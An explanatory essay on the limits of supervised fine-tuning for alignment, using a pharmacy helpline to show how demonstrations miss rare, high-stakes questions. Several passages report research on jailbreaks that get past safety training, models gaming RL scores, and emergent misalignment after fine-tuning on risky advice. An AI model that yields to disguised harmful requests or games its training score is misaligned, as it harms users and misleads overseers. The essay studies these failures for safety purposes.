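# Aligning AI by imitation: what supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations cannot cover

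## How a model is trained on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to copy examples. Developers start with a model already trained on a very large body of text. They collect demonstrations, which are inputs paired with the responses they want, and adjust the model until it assigns those responses a high probability. Companies use SFT to teach skills such as mathematics and programming, and also for alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns how to act from an expert's examples, without a reward signal (a numerical score for good and bad results).

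### The model before fine-tuning

Given a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens into which software splits every text. The vocabulary of Meta's Muse Glimmer has 202,048 entries, according to the company's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). To write, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

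The model gets its probabilities from pretraining. Developers run it over web pages, computer code and other documents, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This gives the model broad knowledge and fluent prose, but doesn't make it a good assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks. In one of OpenAI's samples, the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a sensible continuation, since a page with one such instruction may well contain a list of them, but it is useless as an answer. Fortune (2022)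 described this failure to follow instructions as an alignment problem in OpenAI's only commercial product.

### Ten thousand answers from a pharmacy

Demonstrations teach a model things that pretraining doesn't. An introduction to supervised fine-tuning by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes examples such as a worked solution to a maths problem and a polite refusal to explain how to commit a crime.

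Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants an assistant to answer written questions on its helpline. It collects 10,000 questions that customers sent over the past year, and its pharmacists write the reply they would want each customer to get. About 6,000 of the questions concern opening hours, stock and repeat prescriptions. Another 3,100 are about how to take or store a medicine, and the remaining 900 are about side effects and combining medicines. One customer forgot last night's blood pressure tablet and asks whether to take two tonight. The pharmacist says no, and tells the customer to take only tonight's tablet and to ring the pharmacy if they have missed several days. The chain now has 10,000 examples of good answers, though it has never written a definition of one.

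### The loss, token by token

Call the customer's question *x* and the pharmacist's reply *y*, and number the reply's tokens from *y*₁ to *y*_T. The model produces a reply one token at a time, so its probability of producing exactly the pharmacist's reply is a product: the probability of the first token given the question, times the probability of the second given the question and the first token, and so on to the end. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and putting a minus sign in front turns it into a penalty. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) derives the SFT loss in just these steps:

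$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*y*_{<t} stands for the tokens of the reply before token *t*. Suppose a reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.09, and the three penalties are about 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. A token with probability 1 has a penalty of zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training loss is the average of these penalties over the demonstrations.

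The sum in the formula runs over the reply only, so the model is not penalised for failing to predict the customer's question. In Amazon's Rufus-Air project (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrations contain 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion count towards the loss.

Every token of the reply also carries the same weight. In the helpline's data, the "not" in "do not take two" counts as much as the "please" in "please ring us". In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) object to this, arguing that common, easy tokens take up most of the training effort while the few that decide whether an answer is right get too little. This is a position paper, and equal weighting remains standard in SFT.

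During training, the text so far, *y*_{<t}, always comes from the demonstrator. Once customers use the assistant, it is whatever the assistant has written, including any mistakes. This difference matters most on long tasks.

To lower the loss, the training program takes a batch of demonstrations and computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly on its own. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next batch. With batches of 50, the pharmacy chain would make 200 such updates in one pass over its data (an epoch), and 600 in three. Real projects vary widely in scale. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which describes a model for planning and scheduling problems, reports an SFT stage of 25 updates with 64 demonstrations in each. Chang and colleagues trained for three epochs on nine million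 demonstrations, in batches of 4,096, on 512 processors.

After training, the assistant answers the missed-tablet question much as the pharmacist did. It also answers questions that no pharmacist saw, because it uses the same parameters for every input rather than looking up demonstrations in a table. An update from a demonstration about a blood pressure tablet therefore also slightly changes the reply to a question about cough syrup.

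It is hard to tell from outside a model how far such side effects reach. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small Google model on four separate tasks and compared the numbers inside the network before and after. Their similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher, where 1 means an identical direction. Chopra then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the same numbers down into more interpretable features. In a late layer, the similarity of these features fell as low as 0.56, and features unrelated to the task changed too. Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder, which was trained on the model before fine-tuning. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that SFT changes only the demonstrated behaviour.

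### Cloning a driver

Robotics researchers had been doing the same thing for decades under the name behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. They record what an expert did in each situation, or state, then use the record as ordinary supervised data, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct output. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes SFT as behaviour cloning in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token from the vocabulary. A pharmacist's reply of 60 tokens therefore supplies 60 states with one correct action for each. It doesn't show which of the other 200,000 actions would have been nearly as good and which would have seriously harmed someone.

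The best-known early example is a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The version that the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988) learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction, and followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned by imitating a person. Someone drove the van at about four miles an hour while the network received the camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. After five minutes of this, the network could drive stretches of road it had never encountered at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

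Pomerleau also noticed a gap in the training data. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the data had no images from the edge paired with a steering correction, which the network would need as soon as it drifted. He used software to shift each camera image sideways, making 14 more that showed the view from a van too far left or right, and to adjust the steering direction to match. This worked because geometry gives the right correction for a van half a metre off centre. A pharmacy has no such formula for turning the answer to one customer's question into the answer to a more unusual question.

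### Why developers want to imitate

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to the AI researcher Donald Michie. The method was studied for skills that people can demonstrate but cannot fully describe. In an experiment Bratko reports, eight students tried to learn to control a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, seeing only four bars on a screen. Two who had succeeded at least once then tried to write programs that captured their skill. After about a week and many versions, none of the programs worked, and the two reported that "some of our control decisions are reflex". Later, one of them gave a learning program two recordings of his own control, and it produced several controllers that worked.

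One should not make too much of this, because by then the student knew what the system was, had a better display, and had made the recordings with special care. A single line of textbook control theory can also do the task, so the skill could be defined even though the people who had it found it hard to put into words. Oddly, the successful clones also reversed the direction of the push about five times as often as the student had, so their method was visibly different.

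Demonstrations are attractive for alignment for much the same reason. A pharmacist can write a kind and accurate reply to a frightened customer, but would struggle to write a rule that separates all such replies from bad ones. Demonstrations also require no score, unlike the main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own responses and training adjusts it by a score for each. Somebody has to supply that score, and a bad one does damage. If the pharmacy chain scored its assistant by customer satisfaction, training would favour reassurance, even for customers who ought to be alarmed. Because of this risk, Chang and colleagues ordered their RL stages largely by how easily a model could game each score, with the easiest to game last.

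Demonstrations have drawbacks, several of which BlueDot Impact lists. A question usually has many good answers, but the loss penalises a model for preferring any answer other than the recorded one. Demonstrations also don't show the model what to avoid. Good demonstrations are expensive, so it is impractical to write one for every behaviour a developer cares about.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

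OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 successor to GPT-3, made demonstrations a standard part of building an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses for the SFT stage. The roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the responses, then collected human rankings of the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the score for RL. Raters preferred the model trained on demonstrations alone to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt, and they preferred the RL models to both.

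Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. This is a reasonable way to get clean data, but it also keeps those inputs out of the data. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors were to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The team left the harder choices about refusal to later work.

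After one epoch, the loss on demonstrations held back from training began to get worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 epochs in total, because human ratings kept going up. This shows that the loss can get worse while the answers improve, so the number SFT minimises is only a proxy for what the developers wanted.

SFT still comes early in most training pipelines, usually followed by RL. The two stages often alternate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a small round of SFT, then RL, then a second round of SFT on the best outputs from the RL stage, then more RL. Some open models skip RL and use only SFT on a stronger model's worked answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes this variant in its survey of common recipes.

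Teams differ widely in how much they expect demonstrations to achieve. The SFT stage in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* uses 1,410 demonstrations, chiefly to make useful attempts likely enough for RL to build on. Chang and colleagues use 9.01 million and argue that SFT is more than a warm-up because it sets the baseline for all later training. They commissioned no new human writing and instead drew on 17 public collections. Several of these consist partly of other models' output, so the expert that a model imitates is now often another model. Developers also still use demonstrations to teach conduct, as distinct from skill. Anthropic, for example, has experimented with a small set of chats in which its model Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas.

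Suppose that after 600 updates the average penalty on the pharmacy chain's 10,000 demonstrations is low, and the pharmacists who read the assistant's replies can hardly tell them from their own. Then a customer sends a question unlike any in the demonstrations. What does a good fit to the demonstrations guarantee about inputs that are not among them?

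## Why no collection of demonstrations covers every situation

The pharmacy chain can estimate from its demonstrations alone how often it will get questions unlike them. Suppose a pharmacist sorts the 10,000 questions into kinds, grouping those that the same advice would answer. Some kinds, such as questions about Sunday opening hours, appear hundreds of times. Others appear once, and many possible kinds don't appear at all. Statisticians call the total probability of the kinds that don't appear the missing mass. If it is 12%, about 12 of the next 100 customers will ask something for which the assistant has no demonstration.

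### Counting the kinds seen once

The chain cannot count kinds it has never seen, but it can count those it has seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is that number, Φ₁, divided by the sample size, *n*:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

If 1,200 of the 10,000 demonstrations are the only one of their kind, we estimate a 12% chance that a new question will be of a kind not in the collection. This estimate comes from removing each demonstration in turn and treating it as a new question. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the only one of its kind, which happens in 1,200 of the 10,000 trials. Each trial uses one demonstration fewer than the full collection, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 0.01 percentage points here.

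The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It came out of codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

The estimate is quite accurate for a gap of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) showed that for large samples the estimate's mean squared error is at worst about 0.61/*n*, which gives a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 demonstrations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a more cautious guarantee that, for any distribution, an estimate from 10,000 demonstrations is within about 5 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. The chain could therefore be fairly sure that between 7% and 17% of its questions are of unseen kinds.

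Both figures assume that the demonstrations are independent draws from the same mix of questions that customers will send later. Developers rarely train on such a sample. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and keeping at most three identical prompts per cluster. This limit stops common prompts from dominating the training, but it deletes repeats and keeps prompts that appear only once, so a Good–Turing estimate from the trimmed data would be too high. InstructGPT's contractors skipped very unclear requests, which probably biases the estimate the other way. The chain should calculate its estimate before anyone cleans the data.

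### One rare question

Suppose that one question in 100,000 comes from a parent whose toddler has chewed a grandparent's used opioid patch. The chance that no such question is among the 10,000 demonstrations is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

The chain would need about 300,000 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of including even one such parent. An assistant that answers a million questions a year would hear from about ten of them.

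A single kind of question this rare hardly affects the missing mass, but there may be thousands of such kinds. If 5,000 kinds each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, together they make up 5% of all questions, and 10,000 demonstrations would include only about 480 of those kinds. For example, a pharmacy chain that stocks 2,000 medicines could be asked about almost two million different pairs of them, and pregnancy or kidney disease would add more kinds of question.

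### How slowly a long tail fills

If there were 1,000 equally common kinds, 10,000 demonstrations would leave a missing mass of less than 0.005%. But text and images usually have a long tail, with a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives an example with 50,000 kinds, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 items, about 17% are the only one of their kind, so by the Good–Turing estimate, roughly one new item in six would be of a kind that the sample lacks.

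More generally, suppose that the *k*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. A sample of size *n* will include most kinds with a probability above 1/*n* and few of those far below it. The cut-off falls at about *k* = *n*^(1/*a*). Adding up the probabilities of all the kinds beyond it gives a missing mass that shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-(1 - 1/a)}$$

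Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same rule for the error rate of a very simple learner, which gets an item right only if it has seen that item before. Halving the missing mass takes 4 times the data if *a* is 2, and 32 times if *a* is 1.25. Starting from the helpline's 12%, the chain would need the following:

| Questions of an unseen kind | Demonstrations if *a* = 2 | Demonstrations if *a* = 1.25 |
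|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6% | 40,000 | 320,000 |
| 3% | 160,000 | 10.2 million |
| 1% | 1.4 million | 2.5 billion |

### Why a small gap is hard to measure

An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters when the missing mass is 12%. But a developer who hopes that only one input in 10,000 is of an unseen kind needs an estimate with a small relative error, say within 10% of the true value.

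Suppose thousands of very rare kinds share a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and every other kind is common. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kinds, in which case the Good–Turing estimate is zero. It has a 26% chance of containing two or more, in which case the estimate is at least double the true value.

A sample of a million would settle this case. However, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method, including Good–Turing, achieves relative accuracy for every distribution, even as the sample grows without limit. Their proof uses two distributions. In both, the probabilities roughly halve from one step to the next, and most steps consist of a pair of kinds, one three times as likely as the other. The distributions differ only in one rare pair, where the two probabilities are swapped. A sample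 that contains every more common kind, one kind from this pair, and nothing else could have come from either distribution, but the missing mass is 1.4 times as large under one as under the other. Any method gives the same answer for the same sample, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Mossel and Ohannessian repeat the construction at ever larger sample sizes.

The errors the proof guarantees are tiny and improbable, so the theorem doesn't show that estimates are usually bad. Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious attempt to find larger errors, though. They also describe cases where relative accuracy is possible. Good–Turing achieves it when the number of one-off kinds keeps growing with the sample, as it does for the power-law tails in the table. Relative accuracy is also possible if the developer can assume that the probabilities follow a simple formula with one unknown number.

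With 1,200 one-offs, the chain can measure its gap fairly well. A developer with only three can't do so without assuming something about the shape of the tail, and the kinds of situation that would test that assumption are missing from the data. The gap is easiest to measure when the tail is heavy, but that is also when adding demonstrations closes it most slowly.

### Writing the missing examples

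Waiting for rare questions to turn up is a slow way to collect them. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes for each reply, 300,000 replies take 50,000 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work, and the chain would still have only about three examples of the chewed patch. A pharmacist could write a demonstration of that case to order in ten minutes. Developers do this in practice. Beam's developers, for example, added a little SFT data for each principle they planned to teach by RL, to get the behaviour started. But developers can only request demonstrations of situations that somebody has thought of.

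Questions that appear only once in the data offer some hints that are hard to interpret. Feldman points out that we can't tell from a single example whether its kind is merely uncommon, with a frequency of about 1 in *n*, or so rare that it will probably never come up again. The chain therefore can't tell which of its 1,200 one-off questions deserve ten more demonstrations.

Models can also write the prompts. *ALMA* (2024) describes how its developers turned 5,000 seed prompts into 100 million distinct ones by repeatedly showing a model three to five seeds and having it write another. Unusual prompts were still scarce, so the team sorted all the prompts into a million clusters and drew at most one from each cluster per training round. This is an inexpensive way to get variety, but the rare prompts it yields are ones that a model tends to write, and they may not resemble customers' rare questions.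 Someone must still check that the answers are right, and for questions about medicines that person must be a pharmacist.

The mix of questions also changes after release. Shen and colleagues include this in their definition of the problem: SFT fits a fixed dataset, while the queries a deployed model receives keep shifting. If a manufacturer recalls a blood pressure tablet, a question that nobody asked last year may become the most common one within hours. People may also ask a machine questions they would never ask a pharmacist in person. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for these changes, because it estimates what was missing from last year's mix.

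### The case for small collections

A good objection to this arithmetic is that neural networks generalise. The calculation assumes that the assistant can answer only the kinds of question it has seen. A capable model may well handle the question about the chewed patch, because its pretraining data include plenty of advice on poisoning and the demonstrations have taught it to answer as a careful pharmacist would.

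The best-known evidence for this reply is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations, three quarters of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. On 300 test prompts, human judges found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples. *LIMA* proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users.

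"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" examined 20 of its model's answers to prompts unlike any in the training data. Four failed, seven passed and nine were excellent. These results are not far from those on ordinary prompts, where 6 of 50 answers failed. Safety was weaker, and the training set had only 13 demonstrations of how to respond to toxic or malicious requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

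Later work supports a moderate version of the claim. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, fine-tuned two small open models on between 3 and 4,000 examples. Even a handful helped, and training on single questions also improved answers to follow-up questions. But scores kept rising as the data grew past 1,000 examples. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, trained a Meta base model on 30,000 deliberately difficult examples. On two chat benchmarks, it beat Meta's chat version of the same model, which was trained on more than 10 million.

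Small sets can work for safety too. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 selected examples gave about the same protection as the full set of 40,000. This saves much more training than collection, because the method picked the 700 from the full set. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares ways of choosing safety examples to mix into fine-tuning. With 150 examples, spreading them across categories of harm gave a harmfulness score of 1.32, against 1.48 for a random choice and 2.37 for no safety examples. The paper emphasizes breadth, but volume had a much larger effect in its results. With 1,000 examples, the scores fell to 0.53 for the spread set and 0.57 for the random one. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports evidence that the advantage of careful selection over random choice shrinks, and can even reverse, as the pool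 or the selected subset grows.

The most careful statement of the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure how much information must be added to a pretrained model to reach a given score on a task, using the length of the shortest program that achieves that score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But the score is an average over inputs, and they note that reaching 90% or even 99% may take far less information than reaching 100%. An assistant that mishandles one question in 1,000 loses only a tenth of a percentage point. The small-dataset results are therefore good evidence about typical questions but weak evidence about rare ones like the chewed patch.

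### What to count once a model generalises

Because a model can generalise to inputs similar to its demonstrations, the chain should count only inputs that are unlike all of them. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, redefines the missing mass as the probability that a new input lies further than some distance from every example. The Good–Turing estimate then becomes the share of examples with no other example within that distance. Of the helpline's 1,200 one-offs, perhaps 900 are close enough to another demonstration for its lesson to carry over, such as a question about a different brand of the same antihistamine. The other 300 have no such neighbour, so the estimate falls from 12% to 3%. Maurer's bound on the typical error is 2.6 percentage points for a sample of this size, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 5%. Neighbourhoods overlap, which complicates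 the proofs. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studied a related quantity, the probability of inputs close to something seen exactly once, and showed that overlap doesn't make its error shrink any more slowly as the sample grows.

*The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) shows that if *N* neighbourhoods are enough to cover every possible input, the expected missing mass after *n* demonstrations is at most *N*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. A model that generalises further needs fewer neighbourhoods, which lowers this bound. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 3.7% for 1,000 neighbourhoods, but for 100,000 it exceeds 100% and is useless.

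The distance is hard to choose. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" differ by one word. The usual answer to the first is yes, but the second combination can cause serious bleeding. A distance based on wording would count the warfarin question as covered by a demonstration of the paracetamol one. The distance should instead reflect how far the fine-tuned model generalises from a correct answer, which the chain can find out only by testing the model. Feldman similarly argues that kinds depend on how the learning algorithm represents its data and need not match any category a person would recognise.

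A model may also learn rules that apply to inputs that look quite different from each other. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data built from a limited set of shared rules. A network that works out the rules can handle combinations it has never seen, so its error can drop sharply once it has enough data. But the theory assumes that a network learns a rule only when the training data contain enough examples to show its effects, so the network could still miss rules that matter only in rare cases.

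Pretraining fills some of these gaps, though it probably helps least with the rarest. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly a pretrained model favours the right concept with how strongly it favours the likeliest wrong one. If the model initially favours the wrong one, the number of demonstrations that guarantees success in the paper's theory rises in proportion to the logarithm of the wrong concept's lead. The theory treats SFT as an idealised form of Bayesian updating, so the exact numbers mean little for a real network. Still, it suggests, plausibly, that the chain may need the most demonstrations for the kinds of question on which it has the fewest.

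## Why the lowest training loss still permits rare, severe failures

Even if the pharmacy chain trains its assistant until the loss on its 10,000 demonstrations can go no lower, the assistant could still tell the parent whose toddler chewed an opioid patch to wait and see. This is possible for three separate reasons, which people often confuse. First, the loss covers only the demonstrations, so it doesn't directly constrain the answers to any other questions. Second, even a low average loss over every question customers will ever send would constrain the answer to each one only in proportion to how often it comes up. Third, an assistant that copied the pharmacists perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

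### Same loss, different answers

Two assistants that give identical probabilities to all 10,000 recorded replies have exactly the same loss, even if one tells the parent to call an ambulance and the other suggests wiping the child's mouth and waiting an hour.

The loss indirectly affects answers to other questions, because all answers depend on the same parameters. Pretraining also makes some answers more likely than others. How far do these two influences determine the answers that the loss doesn't directly constrain?

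D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this across several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the initial parameters. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies differed much less under other changes, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for altered brightness. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

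The same team fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Copies that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other.

Pretraining also has a large effect on when models trained to refuse harmful requests fail to do so. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained billion-parameter models on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in the seed. They put each resulting model through the same safety training twice, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts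 that disguise a harmful request to get past safety training). The average correlation between two models' failure rates was 0.984 when both came from the same pretraining run. It was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

These models had the same training but different scores, because some refused more often overall. The correlation is unaffected by these differences in refusal rate, so it still shows that separate runs fail on different prompts. If the pharmacy chain fine-tunes a new base model on its 10,000 demonstrations, it should therefore test again for rare failures, even if the new model's loss and average ratings match the old one's.

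Repeating only the fine-tuning changed much less in that study, as the 0.984 shows. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a larger effect in its most extreme case, where a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

On the other hand, when developers start from one model and use one dataset, equal loss may well mean similar behaviour on average. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, which also makes it give worse answers on unrelated topics. They varied how the size of the updates changed during training, and looked for a run that matched or beat another on loss while behaving clearly better on those other topics. They didn't find one, and the largest gap shrank as they tested the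 models on more answers. But an average score barely reflects behaviour on rare inputs, and the result doesn't cover differences between starting models.

Disagreement between models can at least help developers find unclear guidance. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, and found over 70,000 on which language models behaved very differently. Strong disagreement tended to indicate a contradiction or ambiguity in the written principles that developers train models to follow. The models weren't matched on loss, so this doesn't test the tie described above.

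### What a rare failure adds to the average

Suppose now that the chain has no gaps in its collection, and can compute the loss over every question that customers will ever ask:

$$\bar{L} = \sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x)$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that a customer asks question *x*, and *ℓ*(*x*) is the average penalty on the pharmacists' replies to it. The penalty uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Each additional nat means that the model assigns the reply a probability about 2.718 times lower, and 20 additional nats make it about 485 million times lower.

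Let the assistant be 20 nats worse than it should be on the chewed patch, a question with a probability of 1 in 100,000. This adds very little to the average loss:

$$0.00001 \times 20 = 0.0002 \text{ nats}$$

If the average penalty for a whole reply is 30 nats, the failure raises it to 30.0002. A test on 10,000 new questions will probably include no question about a chewed patch, so it will show no change. If the assistant also predicts the pharmacists' replies to the routine 60% of questions 0.0004 nats better, that lowers the average by 0.00024, more than offsetting the 0.0002 increase from the failure.

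We can turn this into a general limit. Let *ε* be the gap between the model's average loss and the lowest average that any model could achieve. A model can't beat the pharmacists' own probabilities on any question, so no question makes a negative contribution to the gap. The excess penalty on question *x* is therefore at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{P(x)}$$

With a gap of 0.01 nats, the model can be at most 0.2 nats worse than ideal on a question that one customer in 20 asks. On the question about the chewed patch, it could be up to 1,000 nats worse, which is no limit in practice. If the gap were exactly zero, the model would have to match the pharmacists on every question that customers could ask. Real training only gets close to zero, and the remaining gap leaves room for large errors almost entirely on rare questions.

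A dangerous failure can also add much less than 20 nats to the loss. Suppose that 99% of the time the assistant replies to the parent as a pharmacist would, and the other 1% of the time it advises waiting. The loss on that question rises by only 0.01 nats, because it depends on how much probability the good replies have lost, not on which replies gained it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case. If a demonstrator never takes some action and an imitator takes it very occasionally, the quantity that imitation training minimises stays close to zero. The reverse comparison, which measures how improbable the imitator's actions would be for the demonstrator, is infinite.

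What the chain actually cares about is closer to a harm-weighted sum, in which *h*(*x*) is the average harm done by the assistant's replies to question *x*:

$$H = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

To compare the two sums, suppose that one customer in 50 asks for a closing time and that the assistant gets it wrong 40% of the time. Suppose also that a wasted trip counts as one unit of harm, and the harm to an untreated child as a million.

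| | Wrong closing time | Chewed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Extra penalty | 0.51 nats | 20 nats |
| Added to the average loss | 0.0102 | 0.0002 |
| Average harm per question | 0.4 | 1,000,000 |
| Added to the expected harm | 0.008 | 10 |

Closing times matter about 50 times as much as the patch by the loss, but the patch matters 1,250 times as much by expected harm. The figure of a million wasted trips is invented, but the patch would still matter more by expected harm at any figure above 800.

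The chain could multiply each penalty by an estimate of the harm at stake, but someone would have to supply those estimates, and weighting doesn't help with questions that aren't in the collection. Other training objectives constrain the loss on each example separately. This prevents low loss on common questions from offsetting high loss on rare ones, but it doesn't change the missing mass, which is the probability that a new question is one the collection lacks.

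Something similar happens with rare tokens in pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small language models that differed only in their random seed. The average loss fell throughout training and the models came to agree about frequent tokens, but on rare tokens they ended up further apart than when they started. Part of this divergence is an artefact, since untrained models agree only because each gives every token nearly the same probability. Larger models also moved back towards agreement faster late in training. Still, the experiment shows that the average loss can improve steadily while disagreement about rare cases grows.

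### When an average is good enough

For many uses, only the average matters. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a setting, we care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers don't have to anticipate strange inputs, because they can train on whatever arrives. When the mix of questions changes, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, so the total harm is small.

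Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose that a system makes *T* decisions, that one decision can do at most *ρ* of damage, and that the system makes *k* decisions before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Quadrupling the number of decisions then only doubles the permitted total shortfall, so the permitted average per decision halves. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for convex loss functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. No such proof exists for neural networks, although Christiano expects them to behave similarly. The argument also assumes that somebody can judge each decision correctly, which is itself a large part of the alignment problem.

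In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreversible damage before anyone retrains the system. The bound offers no reassurance there, because *ρ* might be a child's life. The helpline handles both low-stakes and high-stakes questions. If it gives the wrong Sunday hours after a schedule change, a few customers waste a trip and the chain corrects the data that week. But about ten parents a year will ask about a chewed patch, and if the first gets a bad answer, retraining can protect only the other nine.

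Christiano points out that even when each decision is low-stakes, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of them if people can't understand what the system is doing. Still, continual retraining is a reasonable way to handle most of the helpline's questions, which is partly why the rest are easy to neglect.

### Copying the pharmacists' mistakes

If the assistant reaches the lowest possible training loss on every question, it gives each reply as often as the pharmacists would. If they answer one in 200 questions about combining medicines incorrectly, so does the assistant. Always choosing the most probable reply can remove a slip that only one pharmacist in ten would make, but not an error that most of them share, such as relying on guidance that has since changed.

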